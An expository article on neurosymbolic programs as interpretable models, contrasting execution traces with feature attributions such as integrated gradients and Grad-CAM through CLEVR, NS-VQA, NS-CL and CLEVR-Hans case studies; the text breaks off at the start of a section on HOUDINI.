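# Neurosymbolic programs as interpretable representations of learned functions

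## What a neurosymbolic program is, and how it differs from a feature attribution

A neurosymbolic program is a learned function written as code. The code has ordinary control flow (composition, branches, loops), and some of the functions it calls are neural networks. Most machine-learning systems lack this visible structure. A deep network, for example, turns a photograph into a label through many layers of numerical operations. A person can inspect every number in those layers, but few of them will mean anything to that person. Researchers who work on neurosymbolic programs want learned functions to have some of the readability of ordinary software.

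The approach grew out of program synthesis, in which an algorithm searches for a program that meets a specification, such as a set of tests. It searches within a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task, which defines the basic operations (primitives) and how they can be combined. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a monograph that surveys the field, treats the neurosymbolic version as a generalisation of program synthesis. The program may contain neural parts, and besides meeting any hard constraints it has to fit a dataset approximately and work on new inputs. The learning algorithm therefore has to find both the discrete structure of the code, which the monograph calls its architecture, and the real-valued parameters of the networks inside it. Researchers were combining rules with neural networks before the approach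 had this name. In the early 1990s, some compiled hand-written rules into neural networks, while others extracted rules from trained networks.

### The definition and the common shapes

Chaudhuri and colleagues define a neurosymbolic program as a program that uses neural components together with either symbolic components or symbolic compositions. A symbolic component is a function, such as a routine that sorts a list, with a symbolic implementation or at least a specification, possibly incomplete, of what it does. A neural component is a differentiable black box with many parameters and no specification in advance. Symbolic composition, unlike the connections between layers of a deep network, imposes requirements at the interface between parts. For example, a function that counts the items in a list must receive a list.

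A program made entirely of neural networks can therefore qualify as neurosymbolic, as long as there are requirements on how the networks fit together. The Neural Turing Machine, a network that learns to read from and write to a memory, resembles a computer, but Chaudhuri and colleagues exclude it, partly because the interfaces between its parts have no human-comprehensible specification.

However, an interface requirement usually constrains a network only loosely. It may specify that the network must return true or false for each region of a photograph, without specifying that it must return true for cars.

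Several shapes recur in the literature. The simplest puts symbolic code after neural perception: networks find the cars in a photograph and a few lines of code count them, on the reasoning that networks are good at recognising cars and code is good at counting. In a neural module network, a collection of networks plays the part of the primitives of a language. The original version used a conventional parser to turn the text of a question into an arrangement of modules, and trained the modules on the behaviour of the whole arrangement. Training of this kind, on final answers with no labels for the intermediate steps, goes by the name of end-task supervision. A further shape, common in work on control, adds the two kinds of function together:

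h(s) = e(s) + f(s)

Here s is the state of the system, e is a symbolic program, and f is a neural network that corrects e. The program e accounts for the action h(s) only to the extent that f(s) is small, and nothing in the sum itself keeps f(s) small.

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that programs can represent learned functions as compositions of abstract primitives, and that a person can understand such a composition as they would code in any high-level language, through the meaning of its primitives. A later survey by Chaudhuri, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes this as a procedure in which the reader interprets the model by reading its code step by step and understanding the semantics of the underlying primitives. The second part is difficult when a primitive is neural, because a neural primitive by definition has no specification in advance. The reader can look up the semantics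 of a symbolic primitive, but for a neural one finds only a name and a file of parameters.

### Feature attribution and integrated gradients

Chaudhuri and colleagues contrast programs with a common way of explaining a network, which is to score its inputs without changing the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard formal definition of these scores. Let F be a function from n input features to a number between 0 and 1, let x be the input of interest, and let x′ be a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal, such as an all-black image. A feature attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x), relative to the baseline.

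The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, fails as a score because it can be zero even for a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although the output rose from 0 to 1 only because x moved from its baseline of 0 to 2.

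Their own method, integrated gradients, repairs this by collecting gradients all the way along the straight line from baseline to input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient for feature i along this line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over usually 20 to 300 points on the line.

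Four properties of the method matter for the comparison with programs:

- The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.
- A feature on which the function does not depend scores zero.
- Two features that one could swap without changing the function, and that have equal values in the input and in the baseline, score the same.
- Two networks that give the same output on every possible input get identical scores, however different they are inside. This is implementation invariance.

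Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that respects symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four other sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. Integrated gradients still has the properties in the list.

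### One question, answered both ways

Suppose a photograph divides into five regions. Regions r1, r3 and r4 each show a car, r2 shows a tree and r5 a bus shelter. The question is whether there are more than two cars. A neurosymbolic program for it fits on one line:

`count(filter(is_car, regions)) > 2`

The only neural module is `is_car`, a network that receives one region and returns true or false. The primitive `filter` keeps the regions for which it returned true, and `count` gives the length of what is left. Running the program on the photograph leaves an execution trace, the record of each step's output:

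| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| `regions` | r1, r2, r3, r4, r5 |
| `is_car`, on each region | true, false, true, true, false |
| `filter` | r1, r3, r4 |
| `count` | 3 |
| `> 2` | true |

For the attribution, suppose instead that a single network F takes the whole photograph as input and returns a score near 1 for yes and near 0 for no. To keep the arithmetic simple, each region has one feature, xᵢ, which is 0 when the region is black, 1 when it looks as it does in the photograph, and in between when it is dimmed. Suppose also that F depends smoothly, and only, on the amount of car in view, so that F(x) = g(x₁ + x₃ + x₄), with g(0) = 0 and g(3) = 1. With an all-black baseline, the attribution score of r1 is the integral of g′(3α) over α from 0 to 1, which is (g(3) − g(0))/3, or one third. Regions r3 and r4 also get one third each, and the tree and the bus shelter get zero.

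The scores don't depend on the shape of g between 0 and 3. If g stays at zero until the total passes 2 and then climbs, F computes "more than two cars". If g climbs at once and reaches 1 when the first car is fully in view, F computes "any cars at all". Both functions get the scores 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0 on this photograph. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry and gives irrelevant features a score of zero must produce these scores, so integrated gradients shares them with the Shapley–Shubik method, an alternative from economics that averages over every order in which one might reveal the features.

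A user can learn more by changing the input. If the user blacks out r4, the "more than two" function returns 0 and every region has a score of zero, while the "any cars" function still returns 1 and the two remaining cars have a score of a half each. Attributions for several well-chosen inputs can distinguish hypotheses that a single attribution cannot, though in this case the outputs alone would have been enough.

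The trace shows which steps ran and what each one produced, while the attribution shows which inputs mattered to the result and by how much. An attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance gives identical scores to any two networks with identical behaviour, so it cannot reveal which of two procedures a network follows when both lead to the same outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues want this property because training can arrive at different parameters for the same function, and they think it undesirable for explanations to depend on such accidents. They acknowledge the limit, listing "the logic employed by the network" among the things they have not addressed.

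The trace is also incomplete, because it doesn't show what happens inside `is_car`. Attribution can help here. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. They found sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but also a bad one, the name "charles", which pushed the network towards predicting a yes or no answer. A trace that stopped at the network's output would not have revealed this. A user can run an attribution on a neural module inside a program, so the two kinds of explanation are partly complementary. How much attribution scores help people in practice is an empirical question.

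### What the networks output and what they ought to output

Suppose region r4 actually shows a garden shed, but `is_car` still returns true for it. The trace stays exactly the same. Every line correctly records what happened during the run, but the final answer is wrong, and nothing in the trace indicates which line is faulty.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives exact terms for this. In its formal language, a symbolic function always computes exactly what it is defined to compute. A neural network f only approximates an oracle f̂, an ideal source of correct labels (such as a careful human), and the two disagree on some inputs. Every program therefore has two meanings. Its evaluation semantics is the output it produces using the networks' actual outputs. Its ground-truth semantics is the output it would produce if the oracle supplied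 the result of every network call. The symbolic parts behave identically in both. With the shed in r4, the car program evaluates to a count of 3 and the answer "true", while its ground truth is a count of 2 and the answer "false".

Errors can also cancel. If `is_car` accepts the shed and misses a car half hidden behind the bus shelter in r5, both semantics give a count of 3, and the answer is right although two lines of the trace are wrong. Correct final answers are therefore rather weak evidence of correct steps, and training on final answers alone can teach the model to make such cancelling errors consistently. The literature on reasoning shortcuts studies this problem.

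Barnaby and colleagues came to the distinction through a practical difficulty with systems that infer a program from a user's examples. An error by a neural network can make such a system reject the correct program. In one example, the program should crop out each person holding a baseball bat. In a photograph of three such people, a state-of-the-art object detector misses the middle person's bat, so the correct program produces two crops where the user supplied three, and the system discards it. In another, the user wants to count the entries above 5 in a column of handwritten digits. The network classifies an ambiguous digit as 8, but the user reads it as 0, so the correct program returns 3 instead of 2 and is also discarded.

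Their method has each network return a set of plausible labels that very probably contains the true one. It keeps every program that could be right under some choice of labels from those sets, then asks the user well-chosen questions until the remaining programs agree. On 112 tasks in image editing, visual arithmetic and image search, it found the intended program in 98 percent of cases. Earlier question-asking methods, which assume the networks' outputs are correct, found it in at most 65 percent. The difference between the two semantics thus misled these earlier methods about a third of the time, and it may well mislead human readers too.

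The baseball program also has a mismatch that this distinction does not cover. Its DSL has no primitive for holding something, so the program uses `NextTo`, a spatial relation, as an approximation. Even with a perfect detector, it will crop out someone who stands beside a bat propped against a fence. The relation is written in the code as `NextTo`, so the error arises when a person summarises the program as "finds people holding bats".

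### Names as promises

Drew McDermott raised the worry about names in 1976, in a critique of his own field titled "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". One of its targets, as Ireson-Paine summarises it, was the identifier that describes what the programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does. McDermott called these identifiers "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question". McDermott's test was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the researcher could still convince themselves or anyone else that it implements some part of understanding.

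The test transfers directly to the car program:

`count(filter(G0034, regions)) > 2`

A reader can still learn a fair amount about the program without meaningful names. The program applies the same function to each region separately, keeps the regions that the function accepts, and checks whether there are more than two. So whatever G0034 computes, a photograph with only two regions can never get the answer "true", and adding a region can never turn "true" into "false". Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a way to verify programs based on the same idea, by replacing each decision of a neural module with an arbitrary choice and proving that the program is safe under every possible choice.

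Renaming `is_car` removes the program's reference to cars. Renaming `filter` and `count` would lose little, because those names only abbreviate definitions that a reader can look up. The name `is_car` is a hypothesis about a network, so it needs evidence, such as the network's error rate on regions that people have labelled. Even this evidence should be treated with some caution, since Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to the tests themselves. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", but models can pass many of these benchmarks by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data. A high score on a test set of cars therefore shows only that `is_car` works on photographs like those in the set.

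### Three questions to ask of a program

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, attach two conditions to the claim that neurosymbolic models are interpretable by design. The symbolic reasoning must have bounded complexity, and the symbols must mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. We can add a third condition, that the program must be what actually runs. A program can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

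An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output. When the program itself is the deployed model, its control flow is faithful by construction, because the computer executes those very lines. Faithfulness is less clear in distillation, where an algorithm fits a program to imitate an existing network, because the program may describe the network's computation poorly. Marra and colleagues add that even when the program is the deployed model, the trace is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but does not explain how the neural part produced its symbols.

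Module-wise faithfulness is the degree to which each module's output matches what its name describes. In the terms of Barnaby and colleagues, it is how closely the evaluation semantics tracks the ground truth at each network call, not only at the end. It depends on grounding, the link between a symbol in the program and the things in the world that activate it. If `is_car` activates on patches of asphalt, its grounding is asphalt, and it may score well as long as the cars are on roads. Marra and colleagues point out that this problem also limits formal guarantees, because a proof about a program secures what the user wanted only if the symbols in the proof mean what the user thinks they mean.

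Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation and the input. It depends on the reader as much as on the code. Barnaby and colleagues note that inspecting a synthesised program is a significant hurdle for users without programming experience. Chaudhuri counts it as a strength that even short programs can express complex computations, but this may also make them hard to run in one's head. Good predictions also don't guarantee that the names in the program are right. A user who has noticed that `is_car` also accepts vans and buses can read it as `is_vehicle` and predict the program's answers very well, while a newcomer who trusts the name will be wrong about vans and buses.

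## Answering questions about simple scenes: a program compared with a heat map

In visual question answering, a system receives an image and a question in ordinary language and must give a short answer. Questions about photographs often follow patterns that let a system guess the answer without using much of the image. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset with few such patterns, meant for diagnosing what a system can and cannot do. Its images are computer renderings of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials, rubber and metal. The dataset has 100,000 images and 864,968 questions, according to the survey *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022). Software generated the questions from 90 families of templates. Each question comes with a small program that computes the answer using operations such as filtering, counting and comparing.

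CLEVR is therefore about the most favourable case for a neurosymbolic program. The dataset comes with a suitable DSL, which has a word for every property a question can mention.

### A question, a program and a trace

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes NS-VQA, a system for CLEVR with three parts. The scene parser turns the image into a table with one row per object. It uses an object detector, Mask R-CNN, to find the objects and label their size, shape, material and colour, and another network to estimate their positions. The question parser, a recurrent network of the kind then common in machine translation, turns the question into a sequence of operations. The executor runs these operations on the table, using an ordinary Python function for each, and has no learned parameters.

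One of their worked examples asks for the material of a grey ball, which the question picks out as the one that matches the cylinder in size. The scene parser produces this table (without the positions):

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | sphere | rubber | grey |
| 2 | small | cube | metal | grey |
| 3 | large | cylinder | rubber | grey |
| 4 | large | sphere | metal | red |
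| 5 | small | sphere | metal | red |
| 6 | small | cube | rubber | yellow |

The question parser produces eight operations, and the executor runs them in order:

| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| `scene` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| `filter_shape[cylinder]` | 3 |
| `unique` | object 3 |
| `same_size` | 1, 4 |
| `filter_color[gray]` | 1 |
| `filter_shape[sphere]` | 1 |
| `unique` | object 1 |
| `query_material` | rubber |

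A reader can check every line against the picture. If the answer had been "metal", the trace would show whether the table had the wrong material for object 1 or the program had ended up at the wrong object. If the scene parser had mistaken the grey ball for a cylinder, the first filter would have returned two objects, and `unique`, which returns the only object in a list, would have had no valid input. A heat map for the same question might well highlight the ball and the cylinder, but it could not show that the cylinder mattered for its size and the ball for its material.

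NS-VQA answered 99.8 percent of CLEVR's validation questions correctly, compared with 92.6 percent for people. Yi and colleagues trained its scene parser on 4,000 rendered images with every object outlined and every attribute labelled. They first trained the question parser on 270 questions paired with their correct programs, three from each question family. They then continued with reinforcement learning on questions and answers alone, rewarding the parser whenever the executed program gave the right answer. With one program per family instead of three, accuracy fell to 74.4 percent.

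Accuracy is no longer an argument for programs. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports 99.7 percent accuracy both for its own neurosymbolic system and for MDETR, a network with no explicit program. NS-VQA's advantage over such a network is its trace, so it matters whether the trace can be trusted.

The question parser can make mistakes. When Yi and colleagues supplied 500 annotated programs, the parser recovered the true program for 88 percent of questions. Some of the discrepancies are harmless, as when the parser added a step that intersected the correct result with the list of all objects, which changes nothing. The errors of an earlier system, IEP, are more worrying. IEP also generates programs but executes them with neural networks. Even with 9,000 annotated programs, it recovered only about half of the true ones, and it tended to produce long, wrong programs that still led to the right answer.

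The more instructive failure was in the scene parser. In split A of CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of the dataset, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. Split B swaps the two palettes. After training on split A, NS-VQA scored 99.8 percent on A but 63.9 percent on B, the lowest of the five systems in the comparison. Yi and colleagues traced the drop to the attribute network, which had learned to classify shape by colour. The operation `filter_shape[cylinder]` was, to a considerable extent, selecting objects in the colours that cylinders had in split A. Nobody would have noticed this on split A, because classifying by colour gave the right shapes there and every trace looked correct.

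The repair was easy, though. Yi and colleagues trained a separate shape network on greyscale images, and accuracy on split B rose to 98.4 percent without any data from B. They did not change the question parser or the executor. The modular system still learned the shortcut, but its structure confined the shortcut to one column of the table, which anyone with labelled objects from outside split A can test.

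### Learning the concepts from questions and answers

Labelling every attribute of every object takes a lot of work and is often impossible outside rendered scenes. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) dropped the attribute labels and the annotated programs. Their system, NS-CL, has the same three parts, but it learns what "red" and "cube" look like from question-answer pairs.

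For this, errors in the answer have to reach the perception network, so the executor has to be differentiable. NS-CL represents each concept as a vector. To decide whether object o is a cube, a small network called ShapeOf maps the object's visual features into a space of shapes, and the system compares the result with the vector for "cube":

P(o is a cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(o), v_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, γ and τ are constants that shift and scale it, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A filter then returns a probability for each object, whereas NS-VQA's filter returns a list. In the scene above, filtering for cylinders might give 0.02, 0.01, 0.97, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 instead of "object 3". This relaxation keeps the program's structure but makes its sets soft, so gradient descent can adjust the vectors and networks. The question parser must still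 choose discrete operations, so Mao and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning.

| | NS-VQA | NS-CL |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | 4,000 images with outlines | 4,000 images with bounding boxes |
| Recognising attributes | labels for every object | questions and answers |
| Parsing questions | 270 programs, then answers | questions and answers |
| Executing programs | hand-written code | hand-written code, with probabilities |
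| Accuracy on CLEVR | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Mao and colleagues also measured the modules' accuracy directly. On held-out CLEVR images, NS-CL classified each object property correctly about 99 percent of the time, although it was trained without labels for those properties. It was somewhat less accurate on spatial relations, which they attribute to CLEVR having no questions that ask for a relation directly. These results are good evidence of module-wise faithfulness.

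End-task supervision probably sufficed here for three reasons. First, the detector had already separated the objects. Second, training began with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, such as what colour the cylinder is, where the answer is almost a label for a single module. Mao and colleagues found this curriculum essential. Third, the hand-written executor lets the networks influence the answer only through the concepts; module networks without such constraints are a harder case.

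After training only on scenes with fewer than six objects and on short programs, NS-CL correctly answered 98.8 percent of questions that involved larger scenes and longer programs, against 91.9 percent for the best competitor. Mao and colleagues left out questions that required counting more than six objects, which the competitors could not handle. If the concept for "red" had depended on the rest of the scene or the question, we would expect it to fail on these unfamiliar scenes.

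However, Mao and colleagues report that concepts learned directly on split A of CLEVR-CoGenT also classify shape by colour. Where all cylinders have cylinder colours, nothing in the questions and answers favours the right concept over the wrong one. Mao and colleagues avoided this shortcut by freezing attribute networks that they had trained beforehand, and then reached 98.9 percent on split B.

### Heat maps and the grey cube

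In CLEVR-CoGenT, the perception network learned something wrong. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) studies the case in which perception works but the classifier that uses its output learns the wrong rule. Its dataset, CLEVR-Hans, is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes of scene. Class 1 requires a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in all training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images, so a model that has learned "large grey cube" will do well in validation and badly in the test. Class 2 requires a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is metal in training but metal or rubber in the test. Class 3 requires a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no confounder.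 A larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them confounded. The grey in CLEVR-Hans is on the cube itself, whereas most earlier datasets of this kind put the confounder in a separate place, such as a coloured patch in the corner, where a heat map can highlight it.

Stammer and colleagues compared two classifiers. The first was a convolutional network (CNN) that predicts the class directly from the image. They explained it with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse heat map of the regions behind a prediction. In the second, a perception network fills in a table of objects and attributes, much like the one above, and another network, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from the table. The explanation of this second classifier highlights entries in the table, such as the colour grey in the row of the large cube.

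That explanation is a feature attribution too. The Set Transformer is not readable code, so Stammer and colleagues applied integrated gradients to it, with the table's entries as features and an all-zero table as the baseline. Strictly, CLEVR-Hans compares attribution over pixels with attribution over named properties, though it is often read as a comparison of symbolic explanations with attributions. A readable program would also show the logic that connects the properties, as in `exists(large grey cube) and exists(large cylinder)`.

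To see whether users could repair the models, Stammer and colleagues simulated the users' feedback. For the CNN, the feedback was a mask over the relevant objects in each training image, and an extra training term penalised any difference between the heat map and the mask. For the table-based classifier, the feedback marked the entries that the true class rule mentions, with the same kind of penalty. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

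| | Validation (confounded) | Test (unconfounded) | Test after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, CNN | 99.6 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, table-based | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, CNN | 96.1 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, table-based | 96.9 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

Both classifiers learned the confounders, as the gap between validation and test accuracy shows. Before correction, the CNN's heat maps were too diffuse to show whether it had learned a rule about two objects. After correction, they clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but the network still used the colour, and its accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 hardly changed. The table-based explanations did show the confounding attributes, and correcting these explanations recovered about half of the lost accuracy. When Stammer and colleagues gave the corrected classifier the true table, it became nearly perfect, so the remaining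 errors came mostly from perception.

The mask shows only where the relevant objects are, while the marked table also shows that size and shape matter and colour doesn't. Some of the table's advantage must come from this extra information, but a mask over pixels can't express it, which is the point Stammer and colleagues wanted to make. They also tried a much weaker correction, the single rule that grey should never matter. It raised test accuracy on class 1 from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but the gain over all classes was only 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs.

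*TextCAM* (2025) gives a simpler example of the ambiguity of heat maps, using one model that classifies CLEVR objects by shape and another that classifies them by colour. For a blue cube and a red ball, the two models' Grad-CAM maps are nearly identical, since both highlight the object. Using a table of concepts doesn't prevent a model from relying on confounders either. When *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) tested NS-CL on CLEVR-Hans, NS-CL was also less accurate on the unconfounded images than on the confounded ones.

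### Tests of attribution methods

Unlike some other methods, Grad-CAM at least responds to what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the top. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. A heat map that explains what a network has learned should change drastically in both tests. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps for a random network as for a trained one. Their maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

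The signs of the integrated gradients scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the picture of their absolute sizes still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. A person could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of these tests depends on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. So the tests are better for finding faults in a particular use of a method than for ranking methods in general.

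A deeper limit concerns what the scores can tell even when the method does exactly what it should. The car-counting example, in which two different functions had the same scores, is an instance of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near an input x when one feature changes, for instance whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem holds under these conditions:

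- The method has the completeness property described earlier, and it is also linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.
- The feature can vary in an interval around x, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
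- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Then no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. A test's worst-case specificity over all models in the class is at most 1 − its worst-case sensitivity. For example, a test that detects falling outputs at least 90 percent of the time for every model must also wrongly report a fall at least 90 percent of the time for some model whose output rises.

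To illustrate the proof, suppose the loan model depends on income alone. By linearity and completeness, the score for income must equal the output for this applicant minus the output at the baseline, for example 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Two models can share these outputs even if one is still rising at the applicant's income and the other peaked earlier and is falling. Both give income a score of 0.5, although more income helps the applicant in the first model and hurts in the second. Because a rich class lets us change the function freely outside the neighbourhood, we can construct such a pair for any two behaviours and any score.

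The theorem does not apply to linear models, where these methods work, or to plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. It is also a worst-case result, and training might avoid the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict the effects of changing features. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did on images. The image experiments were a rather harsh test because they changed one pixel at a time, whereas people read heat maps by region.

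Their alternative is to query the model directly. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to determine, with no false alarms and over 90 percent sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark. The same approach would settle the question about the grey cube, by rendering the scene again with a blue cube instead and checking whether the class changes.

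*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal check in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. The proof requires only that equally good models can differ in which correlated feature matters more. This problem also affects concept-level attributions. In the CLEVR-Hans training images, "grey" and "large cube" occur together in class 1, so equally accurate classifiers may rely on either.

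### Shortcuts that have their own place

Heat maps should work best when the shortcut is a separate object in the image. A teaching text, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), tests this by adding a small white square to the corner of every training image of a car. The model scored 98 percent on test images with the square and 63 percent on images without it. On the images with the square, the heat map peaked on the square in 96 percent of cases with plain gradients and in all cases with Grad-CAM. *Cluster Paths* (2025) likewise found that several attribution methods exposed a network's reliance on a coloured patch, in agreement with two methods that examine the network's internal layers.

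But a heat map that highlights a marker is evidence of a shortcut only if it would not highlight the same marker in a model without the shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Feature salience*, training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 on similar images to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative.

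All five attribution methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted the watermark both in these networks and in the others, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variance in the importance of that area, while how the network had been trained explained at most 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to salient edges. This weakens earlier success stories, such as a well-known case in which a heat map seemed to show that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may have done so, but the heat map alone was not enough to establish it.

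Recent work also casts doubt on using numerical measures of faithfulness to pick out the good methods. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that common measures give conflicting results, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods changes with the baseline used to delete parts of an image.

### Do heat maps help people?

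*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images. Some found benefits, but many found no effect, and some found that people did worse. Benefits were more common when people judged the AI, for example by predicting its output, than when they judged the image with the AI's help. When people judged the AI, the maps usually helped only where it was wrong. The choice of attribution method made surprisingly little difference. Müller notes that the maps show where the AI is attending but not what it does with the information. The same problem arose with the grey cube.

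User ratings can hide this. In a survey reported in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (2025), participants gave ordinary Grad-CAM maps an average of 3.8 on six statements, including one that the explanation would help them find errors or biases. Müller's review gives reason to discount such ratings, because people often like explanations that do not improve their performance.

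Newer studies measure simulatability, though mostly with language models in place of people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares attributions put into words with explanations that a language model writes about its own answers, and tests which helps predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), written explanations were substantially more useful in such comparisons. However, a language model acting as the reader may bypass the explanation, according to the same paper, so these results are weak evidence about human readers and no evidence for programs. Yi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues call their traces transparent, but neither group tested whether a trace helps people predict the system's behaviour.

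### What attributions can do that the program cannot

One advantage of attributions is that you can compute them for practically any trained network. NS-VQA needs an object detector, a list of attributes and a language for questions before it can explain anything, and most deployed networks have none of these. Attributions also need no vocabulary, so they may reveal something that nobody thought to name. If the CLEVR images had contained watermarks, NS-VQA's table would have had no column for them. If a watermark had disturbed the shape network, the trace would have shown only a wrong shape, while a heat map of that network might have highlighted the watermark.

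This suggests using attributions inside the program's modules, as Stammer and colleagues did with the Set Transformer. The features there were named properties, so the scores had a clear meaning. But attribution methods have the same limits inside a module. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to features inside a model and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect, at about 0.26 to 0.28, and hardly at all with its direction. A heat map would have been of little use for finding the colour shortcut in NS-VQA's shape network, since an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, but recolouring the objects would have exposed it immediately.

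### Why the program works so well on CLEVR

With three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, there are only 96 kinds of object, and a detector can learn all of them from a few thousand images. The attributes have definite values, so labels exist and anyone can measure how often `filter_shape[cylinder]` selects cylinders. The executor computes exactly what its definitions require. The questions were generated from the same operations that it implements, so every part of a question has a matching primitive, unlike "holding a bat" in the image-editing example.

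NS-VQA's accuracy drops when the questions or scenes differ from CLEVR's own. On questions that people wrote in their own words about CLEVR images, it got at most 67.8 percent right. On scenes from the game Minecraft it reached 87.3 percent, and most of its errors there came from objects largely hidden behind others. When Yi and colleagues built CLEVR-like objects from paper boxes and rolls and photographed them, the scene parser recognised most of them but sometimes entered a shadow in the table as an object, which the executor would treat like any other.

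## Counting and finding shortest paths with a library of learned functions

In both CLEVR systems, people wrote the operations, and each question's wording indicated which ones to combine. *HOUDINI* (Valkov, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2018) does without the questions and most of the hand-written operations. It receives only examples of inputs and outputs, such as lists of images with the number of 3s in each list, and searches for a program that fits them. It learns a sequence of tasks and keeps the networks from each one in a library, so later programs can call them. Whether a neural module still works inside a different program is a new kind of evidence about what it computes.

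### Combinators and types

A HOUDINI program is a chain of functions, where f ∘ g means "apply g, then f". The functions are neural modules and three kinds of combinator, a function that takes another function as its argument:

| Combinator | What it does | Example on the list 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
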